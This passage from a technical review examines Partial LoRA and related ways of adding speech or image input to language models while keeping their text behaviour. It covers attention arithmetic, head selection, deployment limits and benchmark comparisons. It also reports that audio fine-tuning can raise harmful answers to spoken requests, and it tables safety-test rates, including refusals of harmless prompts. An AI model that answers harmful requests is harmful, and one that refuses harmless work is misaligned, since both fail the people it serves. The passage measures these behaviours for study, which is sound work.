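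The finished XComposer2 therefore doesn't preserve its backbone's text behaviour exactly. Dong and colleagues write that Partial LoRA serves to "preserve the integrity of pre-trained language knowledge", but it no longer guarantees this after the second stage. The reduced learning rate still peaked at 0.00001. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, full fine-tuning at that rate was enough to make Qwen2.5 persistently answer in German, though that was a different model on a much narrower task. Switching off the added term doesn't restore InternLM2 because W itself has changed, so a developer needs a copy of the original weights to recover it.

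Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) follow the same pattern for the next version, *InternLM-XComposer-2.5*. They freeze the backbone in the first stage, then train every component for 4,000 steps, with the backbone again learning at a fifth of the rate. They then add more LoRA weights for building web pages and writing illustrated articles, but this time they don't describe restricting them to image positions.

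In *A Bounding Box is Worth One Token*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) use Partial LoRA for an unusual input, the location of text on a page. Their model, LayTextLLM, takes the text of a scanned document and, before each piece of text, one vector for the rectangle it occupied on the page. The LoRA term is added only at the positions of these vectors. But they trained all 7.4 billion weights in both stages, so the mask does not preserve the model's original behaviour. They also added 1,000 output tokens for coordinates, which would lower the probabilities of ordinary words unless the software blocked the new tokens.

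| Model and stage | Where the added term applies | The backbone's own weights | Typed prompts exactly as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| XComposer2, first stage | Images | Frozen | Yes |
| XComposer2, finished | Images | Trained at a fifth of the rate | No |
| XComposer-2.5, finished | Images | Trained at a fifth of the rate | No |
| LayTextLLM | Page coordinates | Trained | No |
| BLSP-KD with Partial LoRA | Speech | Frozen | Yes |

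Someone choosing a model for its intact text abilities should check which weights were trained, because "Partial LoRA" describes only where the extra term applies.

### How speech still reaches the answer

If the answer positions use the original weights, the update can affect them only through attention. It changes the keys and values at the speech positions, and the answer positions attend to those.

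A small example shows this. The sequence has two speech positions, s1 and s2, followed by two text positions, t1 and t2. Each input vector has two entries, and each value is a single number. The value matrix is W = (1, 2), and the added term has A = (2, 1) and B = 0.5. Only the values are adapted.

| Position | Input x | Wx | BAx | Mask | Value with Partial LoRA | Value with ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
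| s1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| s2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| t1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| t2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose t2 gives the four positions attention weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. In the original model its attention output is

0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0.

With Partial LoRA it is

0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.3.

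The values at t1 and t2 are unchanged, and the whole increase comes from the two speech positions. With an ordinary LoRA, the output would be 3.4.

Without the recording, position t2 gives one third of its attention to t1 and two thirds to itself, the same proportion as before. Its output is 2.33 both in the original model and with Partial LoRA, but 4.17 with an ordinary LoRA. If the speech came after the text, t1 and t2 couldn't attend to it, and their outputs with Partial LoRA would again match the original model's.

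In the next layer, the vector at t2 already differs from the one in the original model. The layer multiplies it by the original matrices, but the resulting key and value also differ from the original model's. The influence of the recording spreads this way through all the text that follows it, although no text position ever uses A or B.

### Which parts of the update text can read

Luo and colleagues studied which matrices are worth adapting. Their method, Image-LoRA, uses the same kind of mask for images but adapts only the value matrices.

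Their reasoning starts from the fact that, within one layer, an image position affects a text position only through its key and value, not through its query or attention output. In the example above, an update that changed the query at s2 would alter how s2 divides its attention between s1 and itself, but the output at t2 would still be 2.0.

Changing a key alters the weight that t2 gives to that position. Because the weights add up to one, more weight on the recording leaves less for the text. Changing a value affects only the content that t2 receives, not any of the weights in that layer. For instance, doubling the value at s1 has the same effect as raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.4 without lowering the others. Luo and colleagues regard values as the most direct way to change what the model takes from an image, and in their tests adapting values alone did better than adapting keys alone.

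The argument holds only within a single layer, as they make clear. A different query at s2 changes the vector that s2 passes to the next layer, where it produces a different key and value that t2 does read. Partial LoRA on queries is therefore useful in most of the network, but it affects text only from the next layer on. Value-only updates also have indirect effects, because they change the vectors entering the next layer and so can shift the attention weights from there on.

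If the model predicts its answer from text positions, updating the last layer's queries, attention outputs or feed-forward matrices at speech positions doesn't affect the answer, because there is no later layer in which text positions could attend to the result. Those parts of A and B therefore get no gradient from the answer. The update does affect BLSP-KD's input loss, which compares predictions made at the speech positions themselves.

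### Adapting only some attention heads

Image-LoRA narrows the update further by adapting only some of the model's attention *heads*. Each transformer layer has several heads, which work in parallel with separate attention weights and separate slices of the query, key and value matrices. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, each with four sets of keys and values. Luo and colleagues adapt the values in 28 of these 112 sets.

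They attach a rank-1 LoRA to every head, with B set to zero and the mask limited to image positions, then run each example forward and backward once and record the gradient for each head's B. To a first approximation, the squared length of this gradient is proportional to how much a small training step on that head would lower the loss. With 1,000 examples, this scores every head in 1,000 forward and backward passes, while testing the heads one at a time would take 112,000 evaluations of the loss.

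Layers with higher total scores get more of the 28 places. Within a layer, the method shortlists about twice as many heads as it needs, then picks those whose gradients follow different patterns, to avoid adapting several heads that do the same job.

The number of chosen heads varies between layers, so Luo and colleagues divide each head's update by the square root of the number chosen in its layer. With four chosen heads, each update is halved. If the heads' updates are uncorrelated, this keeps their combined size about the same however many heads are chosen. All the heads in a layer share one matrix A, and each has its own matrix B.

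Adapting only selected heads and only their value matrices reduces the number of trainable weights and the computation. The guarantee on typed prompts comes from the mask and the frozen backbone, so it would hold even if every head and every matrix were adapted.

### Typed questions after a spoken one

The model is guaranteed to behave like the original only until the first recording in a conversation. Suppose a visitor asks aloud about the museum, gets an answer, and then types "What is 17 times 24?" The model processes the typed question with the original weights, but the question's positions attend to everything earlier in the conversation, including the keys and values that the updated weights produced for the spoken question. Its answer may therefore differ from the one the original model would give if the visitor had typed both questions.

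Part of this risk exists even when the backbone is frozen, because the connector's vectors differ from the text embeddings of the same words. Partial LoRA adds to the risk because its trained weights can alter what later positions read. For example, training could teach the speech positions to carry a signal for short, conversational replies. That signal would remain in the cache while the model answered the typed question, and the experiments of Loos and Eberle suggest that habits of style and refusal can carry over this way.

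A developer can restore the original model's exact behaviour for later typed turns by replacing the recording with its transcript and recomputing the cache from there. The conversation then contains only text, so the proof applies again, and the model answers as the original would given the same written conversation. This takes extra computation and loses whatever the transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's tone of voice.

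Applying the update only at speech positions does not protect the model's behaviour on spoken requests. The training is meant to change how the model responds to speech, so it may also make the model more willing to answer harmful spoken requests, even if its refusals of typed requests are mathematically identical to the original model's. Tests on typed prompts can't detect this change.

### What the original weights cannot learn to write

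Wang and colleagues say the backbone keeps its integrity in both encoding and generating text. This protects the model's writing, but also limits what the model can learn from the speech data. The update can change the information that the answer draws on, but not how the model processes that information at the answer's positions.

This may matter little for ordinary spoken questions. The backbone can already answer the typed museum question, so the update only has to make the spoken version resemble the typed one. It could matter more for a task the backbone can't do in writing, such as transcribing a dialect into a phonetic notation it has never learned. The speech positions would then have to supply keys and values from which the original weights could produce the right symbols. Loos and Eberle found that this kind of skill depended mostly on the weights in use during the answer.

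Dong and colleagues trained the backbone in their second stage, but this is only weak evidence of this limit. Their first stage used mainly captions with very simple instructions, such as a request to describe the image, so the model had little chance to learn to use images for anything else. It might have learned the later tasks with Partial LoRA alone.

### Why the update cannot become part of W

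Merging an ordinary LoRA into W saves computation. LMDeploy, a software library for running language models, includes a script that does this for the web-page and article LoRAs of XComposer-2.5. According to its documentation, one of the library's engines can deploy only one of these LoRAs at a time, and it must be merged first.

Merging the update into the base weights would also undo Partial LoRA's restriction, because the software would then apply W + BA at every position, including those of a typed question.

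No other single matrix would work either. It would have to give the same result as W for every text vector and the same result as W + BA for every speech vector. In the four-position example, the text vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 0). Any two-entry vector is a combination of these, so a matrix that agrees with W on both must be W itself, which doesn't include the speech update. The text vectors in a real backbone vary so much that they probably cover all or nearly all directions too.

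The software therefore has to keep A and B separate and apply them while it reads the prompt. This adds little computation when the rank is low. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about 4,200 image positions and 850 text positions, Luo and colleagues put the extra computation for Image-LoRA at 5.28 billion operations per prompt. The backbone needs roughly 70 trillion to read the same prompt, over ten thousand times as many. Partial LoRA at rank 256 in every matrix adds far more, around an eighth of the backbone's own computation for a square matrix, but again only at image positions. Once the model starts writing, all new positions hold text, so the update adds no computation, whereas an unmerged ordinary LoRA adds some for every word of the answer.

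The practical difficulty is handling many requests together. Graphics processors are fastest when they do the same calculation for a whole batch, but one prompt may have 375 speech positions, another 3,000 and a third none. The software has to find those positions in every prompt, apply A and B there and put the results back in the right places. Luo and colleagues call this a basic problem for their method and expect that both training and use will need specially written low-level code to reach competitive speed.

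Storing two versions of each matrix, W for text and W + BA for speech, would avoid the separate multiplication. But a second copy of a 7-billion-weight backbone takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the software would still have to send each position to the right copy.

The method also requires a model in which images or speech occupy their own positions. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision instead feeds image information into the text positions through additional attention layers. Luo and colleagues point out that such a model has no clear span of image positions for a mask to select, so Image-LoRA would behave much like ordinary LoRA.

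## How well position-restricted updates work

Restricting an update to speech or image positions is worthwhile only if the model keeps its text behaviour and still learns to handle speech or images about as well as it would with an ordinary LoRA. If the backbone is frozen, answers to typed prompts stay the same by design, so testing them mainly checks the code for bugs. How well the model learns to handle the new input always has to be measured.

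### Text scores after training

The largest measured benefit for text comes from Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues (2025), who taught a text model to generate pictures in *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities*. They used LLaMA-MoE, a version of Llama-2-7B in which each layer's feed-forward part consists of 16 *experts*. A small network called a router selects four of them for each position. They added tokens for pieces of images to the vocabulary and trained on 7.5 million captioned pictures, using a LoRA at every position in one version and Partial LoRA at image positions only in another. The table shows five of their nine text tests, in per cent, and the average of all nine.

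| Test | Before training | LoRA | Partial LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, four options) | 39.91 | 22.08 | 39.73 |
| Winogrande (what a word refers to, two options) | 65.60 | 43.27 | 65.35 |
| NQ Open (factual questions) | 20.30 | 10.18 | 20.06 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 69.50 | 52.36 | 69.45 |
| SciQ (school science) | 87.60 | 65.04 | 87.53 |
| Average of all nine | 60.47 | 45.12 | 60.33 |

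The ordinary LoRA lowered scores by 15 points on average, and Partial LoRA lowered them by only 0.14. The 43% score on Winogrande is worse than guessing, so something besides lost knowledge probably affected it.

Partial LoRA did not preserve this model exactly, because Dutt and colleagues also trained the router and the experts, which process text as well as images. The captions averaged about 180 words, so a lot of text passed through those weights during training. All nine scores fell, by 0.05 to 0.25 points. They would rarely all fall by chance, so the model's behaviour on text probably changed a little.

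It changed surprisingly little, given that the learning rate peaked at 0.0002, several times the rate at which full fine-tuning gave Loos and Eberle's model a persistent habit of answering in German. Dutt and colleagues suggest that the router explains this. In the first layer of the Partial LoRA version, the experts that image positions used most were among those that text used least, so training on images may have changed weights that text rarely used. With the ordinary LoRA, image and text positions relied on many of the same experts. The separation was weaker in the middle layers, and Dutt and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for instance by freezing the experts.

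Luo and colleagues kept the whole backbone frozen. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to locate items in screenshots, then tested it on the 1,319 text-only maths problems in GSM8K. It solved 25.55% of them both before training and after training with Image-LoRA, but 24.79% after training with ordinary LoRA.

The gap is ten problems, 337 against 327, which is weak evidence that the ordinary LoRA did any harm. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the difference, more than twice the gap. Comparing the answers problem by problem might give a clearer result, but the gap would reach two standard errors only if the ordinary LoRA had changed the outcome on about 25 problems or fewer. The training was also brief, with 1,000 screenshots and one-line coordinate answers, so it had little opportunity to do damage. The starting score of 25.55% is very low (Sun and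 colleagues measured 93.56% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B), which suggests that the prompt or the scoring lowered it.

The unchanged score for Image-LoRA is useful mainly as a sign that the software skips the update on typed prompts. Comparing the outputs directly is a stricter check. Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fusion Embedding* for a search model that turns text, pictures and video into vectors. They added sound by attaching a small trained network to each of the backbone's 28 layers. These networks run only when the input contains audio. After every training run, their software confirms that no original weight has changed. They also check that the outputs for other inputs match the original model's bit for bit under the same hardware and software settings.

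The Fusion Embedding code guards against two mistakes that could also occur with Partial LoRA. The first is leaving the added networks off when the training software recomputes a layer during the backward pass, which it often does to save memory. The second is encoding text while the networks are on, which would silently corrupt the text vectors used as training targets, so the program stops with an error. However, the networks are switched on or off for the whole input, so if a prompt contains both sound and text, they act on the text as well, as the LoRA in Granite-speech does.

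### What Partial LoRA added to a speech model

Wang and colleagues built BLSP-KD on Qwen-7B-chat and unfroze its parts one after another. They measured BLEU for translation of English speech into seven languages on CoVoST and eight on MUST-C. They also asked the model questions about 1,460 recordings and calculated Self-BLEU, the overlap between its answer to a recording and the original backbone's answer to the transcript. The last row shows a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the original backbone works from the transcript.

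| What training could change | CoVoST (BLEU) | MUST-C (BLEU) | Questions (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | 22.0 | 20.3 | 45.8 |
| Connector and speech encoder | 22.5 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Connector, encoder and Partial LoRA | 22.7 | 20.5 | 46.3 |
| Nothing (Whisper pipeline) | 24.3 | 23.3 | 50.3 |

Adding Partial LoRA changed the scores only slightly, raising the translation scores by 0.2 and 0.5 points and lowering the question-answering score by 0.8. The translation gains may partly come from extra training, because Wang and colleagues unfroze the parts in successive stages and did not report a version that trained for longer without Partial LoRA.

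The fall in Self-BLEU is a slight problem for the method. The distillation loss trains the model to respond to speech as the backbone responds to text, which is close to what Self-BLEU measures, so more trainable weights might be expected to raise it. The written continuations in the training data all came from a single instruction, and the added weights may have fitted that task at the expense of others. However, Self-BLEU also falls when an answer is equally good but worded differently. Wang and colleagues adopted it after finding that ChatGPT could not reliably judge the answers.

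These results suggest that Partial LoRA gave this model little beyond what the connector and encoder had already learned. Wang and colleagues did not train a version with an ordinary LoRA, so we can't tell whether the restriction to speech positions was the reason. There may have been little left to gain, since the training target was the backbone's own behaviour. An ordinary LoRA made a much larger difference to Peng and colleagues' model, which was poor at answering questions about recordings when the backbone stayed frozen. That model learned from written answers to such questions, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement Partial LoRA would have achieved with the same data.

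Tonmoy and colleagues also got mixed results from adding capacity inside the backbone. Compared with training only a connector, their added networks improved results on every test of finding a sound from a written description. They did not noticeably improve results on finding the right description for a sound. On the AudioCaps collection, both versions placed the right description among the top ten results about 74% of the time.

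### Comparisons with ordinary LoRA on images

In the study by Dutt and colleagues, Partial LoRA and ordinary LoRA produced pictures of almost equal quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance. This compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. On the MSCOCO collection, the distance was 12.57 with Partial LoRA and 12.58 with ordinary LoRA. On two other collections, the two versions differed by at most 0.02.

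This is weak evidence about a speech model that answers in text. The experts were trained in both versions, so much of the new ability may have come from weights outside the LoRA. Also, a model that generates a picture predicts most of its pieces from earlier image positions, where Partial LoRA is on, while a speech model writing an answer uses only the original weights at its text positions.

Luo and colleagues' tests are closer to that situation, because their models take images as input and answer in text. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction and must write the coordinates to click. They trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 581, and did this at four image resolutions, while the text stayed at about 850 positions. The ordinary LoRA adapted queries and values in every head. Image-LoRA adapted only the values at image positions, in a quarter of the heads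 in the 7-billion-weight model and an eighth in the 72-billion-weight model. The table shows the percentage of correct clicks.

| Image positions | 7B, original | 7B, LoRA | 7B, Image-LoRA | 72B, original | 72B, LoRA | 72B, Image-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,195 | 22.38 | 37.18 | 37.35 | 46.47 | 58.18 | 58.35 |
| 3,367 | 14.97 | 30.12 | 30.98 | 45.44 | 54.04 | 55.94 |
| 2,534 | 8.95 | 25.30 | 24.44 | 43.89 | 50.60 | 50.09 |
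| 1,677 | 9.12 | 20.48 | 18.24 | 32.19 | 40.45 | 36.49 |

Image-LoRA did as well as the ordinary LoRA or slightly better at the two higher resolutions, and worse at the two lower ones. The gap was largest for the bigger model at the lowest resolution, where Image-LoRA got 23 fewer screenshots right and improved only about half as much as the ordinary LoRA.

Image-LoRA differs from the ordinary LoRA in three ways, so the gap need not come from the restriction on positions. For the smaller model, Luo and colleagues' additional experiments make it possible to change one thing at a time. At the lowest resolution the scores were:

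| Matrices adapted | Heads | Positions | Correct clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and values | All | All | 20.48% |
| Values | All | All | 19.45% |
| Values | All | Images only | 19.28% |
| Values | 28 of 112 | Images only | 18.24% |

Leaving out text positions lowered the score by 0.17 points, or one screenshot. Dropping the queries and dropping most of the heads each lowered it by six screenshots. At the other three resolutions, restricting only the positions changed the result by −1, −6 and +6 screenshots. The restricted version also rescales its update, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the restriction. It is still the best available evidence on the restriction itself, and it shows no consistent drop. There is no such breakdown for the 72-billion-weight model, which had the largest gap.

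The small leads at high resolution are no more reliable than the small deficits. Luo and colleagues chose the heads with a procedure that has two adjustable settings, and they compared several values for these on the test screenshots. At the highest resolution, the alternatives scored between 34.08% and 35.11%, all below the ordinary LoRA's 37.18%. Only the default beat it, with 37.35%, and that lead may be partly luck.

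Other tasks showed even smaller differences. RefCOCO asks the model to find an object from a description, and TextVQA asks about writing in pictures.

| Test | Model | LoRA | Image-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, 851 image positions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.40 | 93.60 |
| RefCOCO, 426 image positions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.20 | 93.00 |
| RefCOCO | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| RefCOCO | InternVL3-8B | 92.85 | 92.50 |
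| TextVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.27 | 86.22 |
| Questions about videos | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.0 | 78.4 |

On RefCOCO, Image-LoRA was only 0.2 points behind, or one of the 500 test pictures, with 426 image positions, about half as many as the text positions. Having few image positions is therefore not enough to explain the deficit on screenshots. However, RefCOCO is an easier test, and the original model already scored 83% at this resolution.

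### When the restriction may help

A model can sometimes guess an answer from the question without using the picture. Luo and colleagues tested this with ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with three pictures. The question's wording suggests the correct answer for only one of the three. They trained on the pictures with the expected answer and tested on the other two, where Image-LoRA outperformed ordinary LoRA by 7.67%.

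An ordinary LoRA can learn to map the question's words directly to the expected answer, because it changes the calculations at those words. Image-LoRA has fewer ways to learn this shortcut. This is a plausible explanation for the result, but using fewer heads and restricting the update to values could also have helped, and no breakdown separates their effects on this test. A speech developer might look for a similar effect where a typed instruction makes one answer likely but the recording supports another.

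Image-LoRA also needs less computation for the update. In the smaller model, on the largest screenshots, it used 15.85 billion operations per training example, compared with 76.53 billion for the ordinary LoRA. Restricting the ordinary LoRA to values would alone have cut its total to 27.83 billion. Image-LoRA also trained a quarter as many weights as the ordinary LoRA.

These figures exclude the frozen backbone. With it included, the 61 billion operations saved are less than 0.1% of the total for the same prompt. Luo and colleagues don't report training times, and the difficulty of batching could easily add more time than the skipped operations save. The reason to restrict positions is therefore much more the effect on the model's behaviour than any savings in compute or time.

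### How much speech models rely on changes at text positions

Wei, Miao and colleagues (*MokA*, 2025) found a reason to expect Partial LoRA to learn less than an ordinary LoRA. They trained an ordinary LoRA on Llama 2 with speech and text together, then switched it off at some positions while the model read the prompt. The model did nearly as well with the LoRA on only at text positions as with it on everywhere, but noticeably worse with it on only at speech positions. The same happened with pictures and video.

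So most of the useful change in an ordinary LoRA seems to happen at text positions, where Partial LoRA changes nothing. Partial LoRA may still perform better than an ordinary LoRA whose update is switched off at text positions after training, because the ordinary LoRA had learned to rely on the update at both text and speech positions. If the update is off at text positions from the start, training has to get more of the improvement from speech positions. The screenshot results suggest that this is possible, at least for image positions.

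Wei and colleagues also gave speech and text a LoRA each. This raised accuracy on two collections of questions about speech, MMAU and AIR-Bench:

| Backbone | Update | MMAU | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | One shared LoRA | 30.33 | 31.75 |
| Llama 2 | Several LoRAs, not assigned to channels | 29.73 | 31.91 |
| Llama 2 | One LoRA per channel | 38.14 | 35.14 |
| Qwen2 | One shared LoRA | 50.15 | 44.55 |
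| Qwen2 | Several LoRAs, not assigned to channels | 50.45 | 41.13 |
| Qwen2 | One LoRA per channel | 54.05 | 47.01 |

The version with unassigned LoRAs had as many matrices as the one with a LoRA per channel but did no better overall than a single LoRA, so the improvement seems to come from treating speech and text separately. Wei and colleagues' own method keeps a separate matrix A for each channel, shares B and adds attention between the channels. It did better still, with 38.44 and 39.64 on Llama 2. In a test with images, it took 13% longer to run than an ordinary LoRA.

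Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, found a larger benefit from using separate LoRAs in robot control. They took a model that moves a robot arm according to typed instructions and trained it to follow spoken ones too, with one LoRA at audio positions and another at text and action positions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in two simulated sets, each tested 500 times.

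| Version | Spatial, familiar voices | Spatial, new accents | Object, familiar voices | Object, new accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two LoRAs | 89.2 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| One shared LoRA | 69.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 38.0 |

When the accent was new, the version with a shared LoRA lost nearly half its successes on one set, while the version with two LoRAs lost very little. Nan and colleagues attribute this to the shared LoRA overfitting to the training voices. But the version with two LoRAs also had twice as many adapter weights in the backbone, and its audio LoRA learned more slowly during the final stage. The study does not separate these effects. A pipeline with a speech recogniser completed about 95% of the tasks, but took three times as long to start moving.

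The first stage of this training updated only the connector and the audio LoRA, with the original model's outputs for typed instructions as the target. At that point the system was a form of Partial LoRA. Nan and colleagues then trained the text and action LoRA on robot demonstrations. They report results only after this second stage, so the contribution of the audio LoRA alone is unknown.

### The trade-off between preserving text and learning speech

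Both of these designs change text positions, so typed prompts lose the protection that Partial LoRA provides. A developer could restore it for fully typed prompts by switching off the text LoRA when the input contains no speech, much as Granite-speech does with its single LoRA. The model could then learn to write its answers to speech differently while answering fully typed prompts exactly as before.

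This makes an ordinary LoRA with a switch the most relevant alternative to Partial LoRA. If each conversation is either all speech or all text, the switch gives the same guarantee and lets the model learn more. Partial LoRA has an advantage only in mixed conversations, but it does not adapt the positions where the model writes its answer.

Methods that don't restrict positions involve a similar trade-off. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (2025) compares ordinary LoRA with full fine-tuning that uses a different learning rate for each layer. The layer-wise rates preserved slightly more accuracy on typed questions (57.6% against 56.7%), but LoRA did better on spoken ones. The paper attributes this to the layer-wise method's more conservative updates, which help preserve text ability but limit adaptation to speech.

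### Comparisons that are still missing

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Nan and colleagues compared Partial LoRA with ordinary LoRA on speech, and Dong and colleagues, who introduced the method, didn't compare the two on images. Dong and colleagues credit Partial LoRA with part of XComposer2's success, but their tables compare the finished model only with other models. Their writing test omits the original InternLM2, so it can't show whether the model's writing got better or worse.

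Comparing a restricted LoRA with an unrestricted one would often take little extra work. *AuRA* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a LoRA in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-7B so that the model could understand speech without a separate encoder. The software already marks which positions hold audio, because the training loss compares the vectors there with those of a speech recogniser. The LoRA acts at every position, and half of the training examples are text-only questions. Using the same marks to restrict the LoRA to audio positions would have tested the restriction directly.

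Existing tests of restricted updates were also undemanding. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight backbone from 2023, and the language model in Nan and colleagues' robot has about 2 billion weights. Luo and colleagues tested a 72-billion-weight model, but their main comparisons used only one or two thousand training examples per task, a limit they acknowledge. A small update may have enough capacity for that many examples and still perform worse than an ordinary LoRA on millions. The answers were also coordinates, translations or short replies that the backbone could already produce.

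The guarantee doesn't cover text that follows a recording in the same prompt. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) describes experiments with Ultravox, a speech model, on prompts whose text contradicts the recording. Before training, the model followed the text in 49.4% of cases. Training on such prompts, with the recording always correct, lowered this to 25.5% when a LoRA changed the backbone but raised it to 75.9% when only the connector could change. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on recordings without text by about 25 points.

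Partial LoRA partly resembles each of these versions. It changes the backbone's calculations, but, like a connector, it can influence the text only through the speech positions. It is therefore unclear from the experiment which way Partial LoRA would shift the model's behaviour, and a developer would have to test it.

Roh and colleagues found that training on harmless audio could more than double the rate of harmful answers to speech, but Wang, Dutt, Luo and their colleagues did not report testing whether their models refuse harmful requests. They also did not test typed questions that follow a recording in the same conversation. A developer could test both by having the fine-tuned model answer a harmless spoken question, then typing a harmful request and comparing the model's next-token probabilities with those of the original model in the same conversation, with the recording replaced by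 its transcript. Repeating the test with only the connector trained would show how much of the difference comes from Partial LoRA.

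## Designs that leave the original weights in place

Partial LoRA is one of several ways to add speech to a model without changing the backbone's original weights. A developer can also train only the connector, give each input channel its own LoRA, insert new layers, or switch an update on partway through a prompt. With all of these designs, the developer can recover the original model. But typed prompts get exactly the original output only if the model uses none of the new weights to process them, which sometimes depends on the software as well as the design.

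### Training only the connector

The simplest option is to freeze the whole backbone. A typed prompt never passes through the connector, so every step from the embedding table to the next-token probabilities stays exactly the same. This is also true for any text that comes before a recording.

In *Speech-Omni-Lite*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) added speech this way to Qwen3-VL-8B, which already handled text and images. Their connector has 415 million weights and includes six transformer layers. They trained it on about 4,100 hours of transcribed speech, then mainly on 430,000 spoken questions with written answers. They also moved it to a backbone with 32 billion weights, retraining only the connector's last matrix. The table compares both versions with Qwen2.5-Omni, whose developers also trained the language model.

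| Test | Frozen 8B | Frozen 32B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, clean (% of words wrong) | 4.39 | 3.58 | 2.31 |
| English audiobooks, harder (% of words wrong) | 9.22 | 7.75 | 4.19 |
| Llama Questions, spoken (% correct) | 85.00 | 86.00 | 79.67 |
| Web Questions, spoken (% correct) | 51.50 | 66.60 | 61.60 |
| TriviaQA, spoken (% correct) | 56.80 | 71.80 | 57.20 |

The frozen models answer questions well but transcribe less accurately. Tao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the small amount of speech data, but the backbones also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. In Peng and colleagues' better-controlled comparison, freezing the backbone made transcription somewhat worse and answers about recordings much worse.

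When the backbone is frozen, all the adaptation has to happen in the connector. Tao and colleagues got their best transcription from connectors with transformer layers, whereas Kielian and colleagues did well with a single matrix, probably in part because their connector received rich vectors from Whisper while Tao's received only five numbers per speech token. *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track* (2026) reports error rates above 200%, or more than two errors per spoken word, when only a simple connector was trained. The team suspects that its new backbone's narrower embeddings required a more precise mapping, and it switched to a larger connector.

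Even with the backbone frozen, training the connector can change how the model answers speech. The connector supplies vectors that the backbone has never received before, and the developer trains it until those vectors make the desired answers likely. Prefix tuning, an older method, adapts a frozen model to a task by training only a few vectors placed before the prompt. A connector's vectors can likewise carry more than the speaker's words, so it could learn to add the equivalent of "reply briefly" to every question. Tao and colleagues write that their design can continue to use the backbone's existing safety training. That is true for typed requests, but their main experiments measure transcription, question answering and voice quality, not refusals of spoken requests.

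A developer can reduce this freedom by training the connector to reproduce text embeddings. In *Align, Integrate, and Fire* (2026), the connector produces one vector z_j for each token of the transcript, and part of the loss compares it with that token's embedding e_j:

L = Σ‖z_j − e_j‖² / Σ‖e_j‖².

A connector that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. At a loss of 0, the backbone would receive the same input as it would from a typed prompt and give the same answer, but that input would carry no information about the speaker's tone of voice. *SpeechMapper* (2026) also trains the connector against the embedding table first, then adapts it briefly with the full frozen backbone in a way meant to avoid overfitting to particular prompts.

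### A separate set of weights for each channel

CogVLM, a vision-language model from 2023, gave image positions their own attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer, while text positions kept using the frozen originals. As with Partial LoRA, the model's responses to typed prompts were unchanged, but the added matrices roughly doubled the size of the language model.

Phi-4-Multimodal uses much smaller additions. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a frozen text model of 3.8 billion weights, Phi-4-Mini, with a LoRA of 370 million weights for images and another of 460 million for speech. Each LoRA acts at every position, including text. In Hugging Face's *modeling phi4mm*, the model's published code, the type of input determines which one is on:

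| Input | Active LoRA |
|---|---|
| Text only | None |
| Speech, with or without text | Speech |
| Images, with or without text | Vision |
| Images and speech | Vision |

Fully typed prompts therefore use only the original weights, and preservation should be exact.

When a spoken question comes with a picture, the speech LoRA is off and the vision LoRA handles both. Microsoft therefore trained the vision LoRA further on pictures with synthetic spoken questions. On four tests about diagrams, charts and documents, the model averages 82.4% with typed questions and 72.2% with spoken ones, though the two sets of questions may not match exactly.

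This extra training also changed the weights that handle pictures with typed questions. Microsoft mixed in earlier text and image data to maintain that ability, but this replay does not preserve it exactly.

The active LoRA also affects text that comes before a recording. If someone types three questions and speaks the fourth, the speech LoRA applies to the three typed turns, so the software has to recompute their keys and values. The LoRA stays on for a typed fifth question because the conversation still contains sound.

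The software can also apply the wrong LoRA, or none. Hugging Face's code uses one mode for a whole batch of prompts and takes it from the first entry if there are several. A typed prompt batched with a spoken one could therefore run with the speech LoRA on. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can automatically apply the LoRA registered for a prompt's channel. But according to its documentation on GitHub, it allows only one LoRA per prompt, and if a prompt contains two channels with registered LoRAs, it applies neither.

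Microsoft writes that performance on pure text is unchanged, yet its own safety tests on typed prompts give different results for the two models:

| Typed test | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, English | 3.75% | 4% |
| Harmful answers, English, with known jailbreaks | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Harmful answers, average of eight languages | 3.91% | 5.06% |
| Refusals of harmful prompts (XSTest) | 93.5% | 92% |
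| Refusals of harmless prompts (XSTest) | 20.8% | 26.4% |

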